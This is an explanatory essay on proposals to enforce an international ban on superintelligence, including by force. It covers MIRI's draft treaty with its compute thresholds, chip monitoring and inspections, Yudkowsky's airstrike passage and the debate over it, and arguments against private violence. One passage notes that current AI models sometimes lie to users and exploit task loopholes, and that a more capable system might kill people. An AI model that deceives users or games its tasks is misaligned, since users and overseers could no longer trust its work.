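# Enforcing an AI treaty by force, and preventive strikes on AI projects

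## What separates enforcing a treaty from striking first?

Several companies openly aim to build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would be a system far above human level at nearly all of these tasks, and nobody is publicly known to have built one. Some researchers believe the first could kill everyone. Some of them want an international ban that states would enforce, as a last resort, by destroying a data centre. Other writers discuss strikes or sabotage by one state against a rival's AI project with no treaty in place. Both involve force against computing sites, and people often treat them as one proposal. To tell them apart, readers need to know who orders the force, against whom, under what rule and after what warning.

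The most developed proposal for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. The paper traces the danger to the way engineers make modern AI. An automated training process sets the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, and no one can give the model a particular goal by editing them. Current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. A far more capable system with unintended goals might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might advance well beyond human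 level in only months or a few years.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from the top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. These estimates are opinions about an event with no precedent. MIRI's staff are at the pessimistic end of the range. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the default outcome of near-term superintelligence. Their colleagues argue that a lower probability would still justify a ban, because regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere already take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%.

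### Why computing sites are the point of control

The MIRI draft mainly regulates hardware, because software is easy to copy and hide. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, takes thousands of specialised chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, which is a reason to keep the chips together. NVIDIA designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of a lithography machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would therefore have few factories to watch. Governments could look for large existing sites through supply-chain records, electricity use, informants and espionage.

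The draft limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026) compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. According to the same summary, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ban would cover runs a tenth that size.

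The same features make a site easy to check and easy to attack. A building full of scarce chips stays where it is, foreign intelligence services can find it, and its owner would struggle to replace the chips if the few suppliers refused to sell. Barnett and Scher judge that visibility and the potential for sabotage are both probably high as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they add that this could change.

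The computation needed to train a dangerous model could fall quite fast. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. If that rate held, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴/3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, after four years. After five it would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the threshold where monitoring begins. This is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms and lets a technical body revise the thresholds. Strikes can't destroy a published method, so attacking buildings can protect a ban only while dangerous training still needs large buildings.

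### Six cases

A pre-emptive attack forestalls an enemy attack that is about to happen. The textbook example is Israel's strike in 1967, when Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai. A preventive attack removes a danger that is not imminent but may arise later, as when Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, in 1981. Neither definition fits an AI project very well, because both involve a hostile enemy, and a government that trains a superintelligence may wish nobody harm and may die along with everyone else. Article XII of the MIRI draft, which covers the use of force, contains the word "pre-emptive", but it requires the forbidden activity to be under way or imminent, not the catastrophe that activity might cause. Much of what the article permits would therefore be preventive by the definitions used here.

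The moral terms come from the ethics of self-defence. Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, reports that philosophers generally agree on four conditions: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some ground for preferring the defender's interests to the target's, and the force is both proportionate and necessary. Force is proportionate only if its harm is not excessive relative to the good it secures, and necessary only if no less harmful means would achieve the aim. A common ground for preferring the defender is that the target is liable, meaning that because of how the target has acted, harming them to avert the threat does not wrong them. An engineer who knowingly runs a forbidden training job might be liable, but a cleaner in the same building probably isn't. The staff of a commercial data centre are civilians, and Frowe (2021), in *The ethics of war*, notes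 significant disagreement over how far civilians are liable to attack in war.

The table lists six uses of force that people tend to confuse. The entries on deaths are rough judgements about a typical case of each.

| Case | Who decides | Did the target agree to the rule? | Was it warned? | Can it avoid the force by complying? | Deaths expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Police close an illegal site at home | The state, subject to its courts | Not personally; the law binds all residents | Yes, by published law | Yes | None or very few |
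| 2. Force against a treaty party that breaks its promise | One or more other parties | Yes | Yes, by the treaty and usually by earlier sanctions | Yes | Few at the site; many more if war follows |
| 3. Force against a non-party once most states have a ban | One or more parties | No | Yes, if the parties make the threat plain | Yes, by stopping or by joining | Few at the site; many more if war follows |
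| 4. One state's strike on a rival's project, with no treaty | The attacking state alone | No; there is no common rule | Perhaps | Perhaps, by giving up a project the attacker may itself pursue | Few at the site; very many if great powers fight |
| 5. An act chosen although it is expected to kill very many people | Whoever has the means, in practice a government | Varies; most victims had no say | Varies | Most victims cannot | Very many, as the likely result |
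| 6. Violence by private persons | The attacker alone | No | Usually not | Not reliably | Usually few |

Defenders of a ban start from the model of domestic policing. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxation is ultimately backed by a gun. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that lawful force still differs from banditry because it is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided": people can learn the rules, pay their taxes and not get shot. He is describing a well-run state, not every state. One reader objected in a comment that real governments make exceptions to their own rules and use violence capriciously, so state force is not always predictable. Consent, however, matters little in policing, since the criminal code applies to operators of illegal sites even though they never signed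 it.

Consent matters more between states. Under Article XII, the parties promise not to treat a proper "Protective Action", the draft's term for measures ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, as an act of aggression, and not to retaliate for it. A government that joins has accepted in advance that such measures may be used against it. But the procedure is looser than a court's. Any party may act alone on "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, after trying sanctions and similar steps unless time is short. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, reviews each action for compliance, though the article does not require the acting state to get its permission beforehand. The article also sets no limit on deaths. It requires that force be necessary and proportionate and that parties minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

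A strike without a treaty does not enforce any agreed rules. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Such a threat can be clear, and the target can escape it by stopping, but the attacker need not accept any limit on its own research. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high. MIRI argues for a treaty partly because it expects that states that understand the danger from AI may attack foreign AI projects anyway. It presents inspections and a procedure for disputes as ways to make such attacks unnecessary.

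Case 5, an act whose author expects it to kill very many people, differs in kind from the other cases because it is defined by its foreseen result and not by the standing of whoever orders it. A government could commit such an act with or without a treaty. "Expected" has two meanings that give different answers here. Suppose a strike would kill 100 people at the site and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear exchange that kills ten million (invented figures). The likely toll is 100, but the expected toll in the statistical sense, which weights each outcome by its probability, is about 10,100. Case 5 covers acts whose likely result is mass death, such as deliberately starting a war that will kill millions on the grounds that extinction would kill more. A limited strike with a small chance of catastrophe falls outside it, even if the weighted average is uncomfortably large.

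Private violence is the form of force least like policing. After the 2026 firebomb attack on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Liron Shapira, a podcast host who also fears extinction from AI, denied that he and others like him call for lawless violence. Yudkowsky rejects such acts mainly because they cannot work. He argues that if one executive or company disappeared, the others would buy the same chips and carry on, so only a rule that applies everywhere would help.

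### The disputed border

The argument about enforcement and prevention is mainly about force against non-parties. The MIRI draft expressly allows Protective Actions against a state "whether a Party or a non-Party". A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the others may make sure it keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence. Whether a state ever signed therefore makes little difference to whether force may be used against it. The draft justifies force by the danger to everyone, and a state's consent only adds to that justification.

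Defenders call this enforcement. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he credits with around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell it sincerely that the site must close or conventional weapons will destroy it. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would not let fear of one stop the strike. He argues that a clear warning keeps the peace, because wars often start when one side fails to foresee what would make the other use force. David Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, instead compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals against a common threat. That comparison doesn't quite fit the idea of enforcement, because police act on people already under their authority, while a defensive alliance claims no authority over outsiders and normally waits for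 them to attack.

Some critics of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME, read it as a plan for preventive war. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, said it called for governments to commit to "pre-emptive military strikes". Another critic knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-signatory unless that state has attacked a signatory first. This critic thought Israel was right to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor, but denied that the raid was a precedent, since no treaty authorised it and it was not a lawful use of force. Although states badly feared the spread of nuclear weapons, they never signed an agreement to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor. A defender can answer that a country that stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention and openly built such weapons could hardly expect others to leave it alone.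 That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how states would behave, and the critic's objection was about what they have agreed to permit.

Warning and a way out are not enough to separate enforcing a treaty from striking first, because a robber who demands money or your life offers both, and so does a rival who issues an ultimatum with no treaty behind it. Defenders can add that the states enforcing a ban also live under it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* meets this standard only in part, because it allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues count it as an incentive to join that members can hold chips "without a protective response from other states". An outsider must therefore either join or give up hardware that members may keep under inspection.

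The number of governments that have accepted the ban also matters. A lone holdout looks something like a lawbreaker if nearly every other government has accepted it. But if only the United States and China have, then two great powers are forbidding a third country a technology in which they already lead. MIRI hopes nearly every government will join but expects to begin with only the United States and China, and Article XII does not require most states to have joined before force is used.

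## What did Eliezer Yudkowsky propose, and was it a call for violence?

Much of the public argument about force and AI goes back to a few sentences that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalled that TIME had given him one day to write his piece. The haste may explain some of the trouble the wording caused.

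Yudkowsky's premise was that if somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die, which he called "the obvious thing that would happen". He thought learning to make such an AI safe could easily take thirty years or more, and that a first failure would leave nobody alive to try again, though he didn't claim that survival was impossible in principle.

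Besides the airstrike, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone may use for training and lower the cap as algorithms improve. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad, and China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He considered one exemption, for narrow systems trained only on problems in biology, and said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

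Yudkowsky then writes that if intelligence reveals that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wants diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also says allied nuclear states should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is needed to reduce the risk of large training runs.

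The passage proposes an airstrike only after states have reached an agreement and somebody has defied it. No agreement existed in March 2023, so no data centre then running was a target. Under the proposal, building a cluster would be enough to trigger a strike, even before anyone had trained anything on it. Yudkowsky did not say what should happen between the discovery and the airstrike, and he included diplomacy as a step before the strike only in his later explanations.

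### What others made of it

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". He had not proposed threatening anyone with nuclear weapons. The headline is closer to what he wrote. He ranked preventing extinction from AI above preventing a nuclear exchange, so a reader may fairly conclude that he would prefer a nuclear war to a superintelligence.

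Yudkowsky clarified on Twitter on 31 March that the nuclear exchange he was willing to risk was one the other country would start, in retaliation for a conventional strike on its data centre. He wrote that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. In 2026 he added that there is "absolutely no reason to nuke a noncompliant datacenter" when a conventional missile would be enough. He also denies ever writing the phrase "bombing datacenters", which opponents attribute to him as a quotation.

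People who use that phrase tend to reply that it amounts to the same thing. It does describe the physical act he had in mind, but it leaves out the agreement, the defiance of it, and the governments involved. Without those, it could just as easily describe a man with a truck bomb attacking the nearest site while every other site keeps running. Yudkowsky says this is exactly the picture he wanted to exclude.

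His clarification goes further than the article in one respect. He imagines that Britain, the United States and China believe large training runs might annihilate humanity, and that Russia starts building a large site. The allies, he wrote, would not think it in their interest to let Russia proceed even if it were "a true and certain fact" that Russia would respond to the site's destruction with nuclear weapons. The article had asked states to accept only "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. He is describing what states with that belief would do, but nothing in the passage suggests that he thinks they would be wrong. The number of deaths would depend on whether Russia fired one warhead at a remote base or hundreds at cities. If the allies expected hundreds at cities, they would be choosing to strike while expecting mass death, even though they used only conventional weapons themselves.

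Critics can object to the proposal's downsides without misquoting anyone. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of the book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that their plan "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". Yudkowsky had invited this kind of objection in a note of 30 March 2023, where he wrote that he had been frank about the downsides so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty wasn't worth it.

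In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered an explanation for why so many people read more into the article than it contained. Some communities expect listeners to consider a claim separately from what it might imply. If a philosopher says that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, colleagues don't hear a proposal to murder the old. In political debate, people do hear such implications unless the speaker rules them out, so "Extinction is worse than nuclear war" sounds like support for nuclear war. Ngo lists reasons why somebody could accept the comparison and still refuse to start a war. They may follow a rule against starting wars, worry that endorsing this war makes others more likely, or have been given the power to start it only because people trusted them not to.

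In the comments on Ngo's post, one reader blamed the audience, arguing that most people can't keep two claims and the relation between them in mind at once, so they substitute something cruder. Another replied that five minutes of thought would have been enough to predict that people would misread the nuclear sentences. The second reader's argument seems stronger to me. "Some risk" can mean one in a million or one in two, and Yudkowsky had placed his comparison of outcomes in a list of actions for governments, so readers had good reason to treat it as policy.

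### How many people are allowed to die?

Yudkowsky made the confusion worse in an exchange on Twitter, which a reader reproduced in an online discussion with some words of the question left out. The questioner noted that Yudkowsky had alluded to nuclear risk and asked, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors, in close contact, to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. As long as that held, he said, humanity would still have "a chance of reaching the stars someday".

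He later deleted the post. According to the same reader, he worried that some people would take it as advocating a nuclear first strike. If that is why he deleted it, the deletion doesn't show that he changed his mind.

The answer contains no number, but suppose that a million survivors would be more than enough. If only a million out of about eight billion people survived, roughly 99.99% would be dead.

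One defence is that the reply ranks outcomes, and a war that kills nearly everyone is less bad than extinction because it leaves a future. Many people would agree with that ranking, and it commits nobody to starting the war. But the question was about what is "allowed", meaning what one may accept in pursuit of a goal, and Yudkowsky answered with a limit. The reader who preserved the exchange had seen no evidence that Yudkowsky advocated a first strike, but thought it fair to read him as willing to trade nuclear devastation for preventing AGI.

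Another participant replied that nuclear powers already accept such a trade. They promise to retaliate against a missile attack even though, once the missiles are flying, not retaliating might save more lives. The reply was that there is "a big difference" between committing to a terrible response to deter somebody and simply preferring the terrible outcome. I find the distinction persuasive because the deleted post contains no threat and no rule that anyone could obey to stay safe. If it states a policy at all, it accepts mass death as such, whereas the article asked governments to be ready to enforce a prohibition.

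The trade also looks very different to people who are less sure that AGI would kill everything. The same critic agreed that nuclear devastation would be preferable if that outcome were certain, but he thought certainty was far from justified, since nobody has a well-tested theory of how these systems will turn out. He also rejected another commenter's claim that billions of deaths were the only realistic result of Yudkowsky's plan, since a treaty might simply stop the training runs. He objected that Yudkowsky was too ready to risk those deaths.

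Yudkowsky makes a point of answering hypothetical questions, even ones obviously designed to embarrass him. He joked that if he ever failed to answer one honestly he would "immediately lose all my magic powers". This habit suggests that his reply was a sincere statement of what he thought at the time. The reply is weaker evidence of what he wants governments to do, because the questioner framed the question and didn't ask about treaties, warnings or data centres.

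### Lawful force and countries outside the agreement

Critics also called the TIME article a call for violence in a more literal sense, because Yudkowsky had proposed dropping bombs. In a note of 30 March, he conceded that an effective treaty may mean "sanctions that will starve families, or a shooting war that kills people outright". He credited George Orwell with teaching him not to hide such things behind euphemisms.

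He then denies that they should be called "violence". He argues that people who say they oppose violence usually mean force outside the law, not punching a mugger or collecting taxes. Yudkowsky dislikes restrictive planning laws and admits that they are backed by force, but he says a man who shot a city councillor for enforcing one would be misusing the word if he called the councillor violent. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong. He allows that one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

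The article was not a call for violence in the ordinary sense of the word. Yudkowsky asked governments to agree on a prohibition and back it with force, as supporters of almost any criminal law do. But that answer depends on the force being lawful, and people dispute whether an airstrike on a country that never accepted the prohibition would be lawful.

In the days after the article appeared, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries that build AI above a certain level, whether or not they had signed the treaty. This, the critic wrote, "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". In the critic's view, talk of a treaty "with teeth" hid what force would be used and against whom.

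In the main reply, a defender drew a comparison with a country that stays outside the Biological Weapons Convention and builds biological weapons. The same defender doubted that a ban on AI would need military force. Once the major countries had agreed on a ban, smaller ones might close their sites, and diplomacy and then economic sanctions would come before any strike.

This rightly makes Yudkowsky's proposal sound less like a plan for war, but it doesn't mean the strike would enforce a promise, because the target made none. Yudkowsky granted this on 31 March. He did not dispute that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and he called an alliance that declares its intent to strike outsiders "extraordinary". He defended it by arguing that a ban requiring every country's voluntary signature would be impossible, while a coalition of nuclear states could at least decide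 to act. The use of force would then be based on the danger and the coalition's strength.

Another weakness of the comparison is that governments don't agree about what advanced AI would do. Nearly everyone agrees about what a biological weapon does, so a government that builds one knows how others will see it. In 2023 one commenter wrote that China's intellectuals didn't regard extinction by AI as a real concern, and that Beijing would see any treaty as an attempt to keep China behind because Washington had restricted chip exports to it. If AI does threaten extinction, a strike on people who sincerely reject that idea may still be necessary, but they will see it as an attack by a rival.

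A Russian reader tested the rule's fairness by asking whether supporters would back bombing an American data centre if China and Russia accepted the ban and the United States refused. Those who answered said yes, if diplomacy had failed, so they at least weren't asking for an exemption for their own side. One compared the American site to a laboratory making an incurable virus. Someone then asked about a ban on nuclear weapons around 1950 that only the United States defied. A sceptic answered that attacking American nuclear facilities would have been justified, but that America, as the only country in this scenario with the bomb, would never have given in. In practice, the rule would probably be enforced against countries too weak to resist it.

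### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Yudkowsky condemned the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he wrote that Altman should fear no force except a government's, applied under a law he could know and obey. He also thought the attack had predictably damaged the movement against superintelligence. According to hearsay repeated by one reader of the essay, the protest groups Stop AI and Pause AI had earlier turned the suspect away because of his open interest in violence.

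Some critics had long predicted that talk of extinction would lead to something like this. Mike Solana, a technology writer, argued in 2023 that the people warning about AI would get someone killed. According to a hostile reader's summary, he also argued that they couldn't mean what they said, because true believers would already be killing people. The second argument assumes that killing would help, which Yudkowsky spends much of his essay denying.

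The critics have a better argument that doesn't assume anyone is insincere. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky told a mass readership that if AI development continues everyone will die, "including children who did not choose this". Two days later he added that he did not expect governments to adopt his policy, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." A reader who believes both statements will think that everyone's life is at stake and that the lawful remedy will probably never come. Most such readers will write to a politician or despair, but a writer with an audience that large should expect a few to conclude that violence is justified. The article did not argue against private violence, and he distinguished lawful from unlawful force only in the note that followed a day later.

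Yudkowsky accepts that leaders of a movement must ask their people to behave, and says that they do. But he says nobody can expect them to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. He argues that if warnings had to stop whenever a disturbed person might act on them, nobody could warn of any great danger, and in the case of AI, everyone might die as a result. He compares the fear of AI with the fear of nuclear war after 1945. People who expected every country to acquire the bomb and eventually use it built a coalition and a system to limit the spread of the weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

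He also accuses some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, of taunting his side in the hope that somebody would turn violent. He says other accelerationists protested, and calls the offenders bad apples in an otherwise good group. If he is right, the taunts deserve blame, but they don't settle whether his own words carried a risk.

An attack that follows a warning wasn't necessarily caused by it, and a true warning of extinction would be worth giving even if it did move someone to a crime. But if the real chance of disaster is, say, one in ten, a writer who presents it as near certainty adds to the danger of violence without making anyone better informed. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they attack Yudkowsky's confidence than when they treat the subject itself as incitement.

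### Predictable force, and force that works

One of Yudkowsky's two arguments against private violence is that people can foresee and avoid a well-run state's force but not private force, so private attacks give them more people to fear. He doesn't say that being avoidable makes the state's force just. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest lives under a bad law, but is still better off than one who can't tell when armed men will come.

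The reader who called real governments capricious raises the most probing objection. This reader accepts the value of predictable punishment but denies that it belongs to states. When the English Parliament took up arms against Charles I, the reader argues, its legitimacy came from keeping to norms that the Crown was breaking, not from being part of the state. The reader adds that people with no other recourse will defend themselves, and would not want all of them to hold back from acting against people who "seem to be trying to kill everyone".

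That is a sound objection to simply equating the state with order. To justify the attack on Altman's home, the reader would also have to show that opponents of AI have no recourse, and Yudkowsky's essay contains some evidence that they do. When the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people as easily from another country. They later added a limit on chip exports, and he was amazed that his remark might have had any effect. Parliament was also an assembly with declared grievances and a public army, while someone who throws a petrol bomb decides alone who is guilty and what the penalty is.

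Yudkowsky's test also raises a problem for his own proposal. A government can avoid a strike by closing its data centre, but the families whom sanctions would starve have no data centre to close. Nor do the people who would be hit by any missiles a nuclear state might fire in return. Avoidability is a good reason to prefer a strike on an announced target to a surprise attack, but it does little for those who would bear most of the harm without having made the choice.

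His other argument is that private violence cannot stop AI, because every executive, researcher and company in the field is replaceable. He also thinks a partial halt wouldn't save anyone. Blocking one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but in his view shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of the people. He thinks only a worldwide halt would help, and no private person can bring one about.

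Several commenters thought this missed how an attacker might reason. Yudkowsky compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. One reader answered that an attacker sees Altman as part of the cause, so a closer comparison would be someone who attacks cigarette smokers. An attacker might hope to gain time or to frighten others out of the industry. Yudkowsky's own account allows for a little delay, which would help people who need time to negotiate a treaty. To show that an attack does harm on balance, he has to show that the backlash hurts the movement more than the delay helps it.

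To support this, he cites statistics that he says show movements with nonviolent doctrines reach their goals more often, especially in countries with functioning police. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent protests backfire, which is the claim Yudkowsky's argument most needs. Others distrusted the research, arguing that successful violent movements rewrite their history and that few scholars want to publish a paper that finds violence effective. One cited the American Revolution and members of the Weathermen, a militant group of the 1970s, who later got comfortable university posts. Another replied that those careers don't show that the group's violence advanced its political aims. I think a lone attack on an executive is unlikely to help, because even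 if the evidence on backlash is mixed, there is a strong case that the executive would be replaced.

Even so, the argument is only about effectiveness, so it gives no reason to refrain to someone who believes that one particular attack would work. One commenter in 2023 drew that conclusion, writing that violence "may be rational" for somebody who expects a sudden leap in AI capability and thinks doom very likely. Yudkowsky chose this argument deliberately, remarking that an appeal to his side's good morals would persuade only some people, whereas the point that violence wouldn't work answers everyone. The argument does suit an audience that suspects him of hiding his real conclusions, but a prohibition that has to hold even when somebody thinks he has found an exception needs another basis.

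In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, Ngo calls the taboo on advocating private violence very important, because individuals who use force on their own judgement weaken everyone's ability to avoid violence together. He adds that when many people dispute a claim of danger, acting on it alone resembles cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating but both end up worse off if both do it. If everyone who feels certain of a catastrophe may attack, so may people who are certain but wrong. By this reasoning, the firebomb attack was wrong whether or not it would have delayed AI by a month. The same reasoning also counts, though less strongly, against a coalition bombing a country whose government has looked at the same evidence and reached a different view.

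## What could a treaty do before anyone used force?

A ban on superintelligence would mostly involve steps short of force. Inspectors would count chips, officials would ask questions, suppliers would refuse to sell, and banks would freeze accounts. A government could back down at any of these steps. The number of steps depends on whether that government has joined the treaty and on who must approve each one.

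MIRI's proposal exists in two drafts. Scher and colleagues published one in November 2025, and the other, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafts share much of their wording and set the same limits on training compute, but they give the deciding votes to different states.

In the If Anyone Builds It draft, every member state votes in a general conference, and a 15-member Executive Council handles inspections and disputes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) have guaranteed seats, and the conference elects the other ten members. A simple majority decides most questions, so the five have no veto. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft starts with only the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. They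 argue that this reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can change the rules faster. Both drafts describe their numbers as guesses.

### Counting chips and watching sites

The mildest measures apply to every member. Each government has 120 days to find all clusters above the 16-chip limit, move them into declared facilities and file a register of the chips and their locations. It updates the register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before any chips move. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Owners keep their chips and may still use them for permitted work. Inspectors also watch the factories, and a plant they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.

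Even honest governments will miss some clusters. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day, and those of more than 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years to find the rest, although their treaty text gives 120 days. Unregistered clusters would therefore be common early on, and would usually have an innocent explanation.

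At declared sites, inspectors can install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matches. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues would also let the council disable chips remotely, which would stop a site without hurting anyone. Current chips lack a secure way to do this, and the drafts cite an estimate of two to five years to develop robust controls. A government that hides chips would presumably hide ones that can't be disabled remotely.

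The drafts require permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a developer submits its code in advance, and the run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can ask for more time. The stricter November 2025 version requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. Existing models may keep running. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had openly released many of these, which no treaty could recall. The drafts instead cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP.

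### The arithmetic of a breach

The 16-chip limit and the training limits fit together. One H100 performs about 990 teraFLOP per second, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations, in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At full use, the two thresholds are this far away:

- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

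No real cluster runs at full capacity for two years. The drafts reach the same figures by assuming 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip runs about twice as fast. They describe this as realistic but optimistic.

The table repeats the calculation for larger sites. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, so the fourth column uses 10²⁷ FLOP as an illustration. This is a hundred times the 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 exceeded. The last column shows how hard a site of each size is to find, according to the drafts.

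| H100 chips | Time to 10²² (monitored) | Time to 10²⁴ (prohibited) | Time to 10²⁷ (illustration) | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 320 years | Harder below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years | Perhaps very hard |

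Intelligence services can find the sites that could train a dangerous AI system soon, and sites that could stay hidden would take longer to train one. Most of the case for verification depends on this.

By these figures, a data centre with 100,000 chips could cross the prohibited line in a few hours, and nothing terrible would follow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and according to MIRI's summary about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. The drafters set the line below the level at which they expect danger, to leave room for better algorithms. That is sensible for a limit on training, but it means that proving a breach doesn't establish that the site is a threat.

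### Questions, inspections and rulings

Suspicion might begin with a satellite picture, a sales record that matches no register, or a report from an employee. Both drafts protect people who report violations. Governments must treat as void any secrecy agreement that would silence them, and must offer them and their families asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues expect this to work because even a secret state project needs many people, some of whom may fear superintelligence. They also considered cash rewards, but noted that a government might see these as paying its citizens to betray it.

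Monitoring also covers people who have reported nothing. The If Anyone Builds It draft has the agency track the employment and whereabouts of scientists who used to work on restricted topics, to check compliance with the limits on research. Scher and colleagues keep the tracking of employment but drop the tracking of whereabouts. They admit that a government could abuse such powers, but think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the winning system.

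Article XI covers what happens when one member suspects another of a violation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, allows ten days for an answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can order a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host must give the inspectors access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search vehicles leaving the site. Both the host and the accuser have to approve the inspectors. A country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

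If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the government give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. How easily it can act depends on its voting rules. Eight members of a full 15-seat council could send inspectors into any member state, whereas the two-member council needs both the United States and China to agree.

### Refusing to sell

Under Article VI, members must presume against any sale of AI chips, or of the machines that make them, to a state outside the treaty. They may sell other advanced chips to outsiders only with authorisation. "Advanced" includes any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better, so the clause also covers smartphone processors. Members could therefore put enormous economic pressure on outsiders, but this would also seriously hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. The drafts leave open whether to bar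 outsiders from renting computing power in member states as well.

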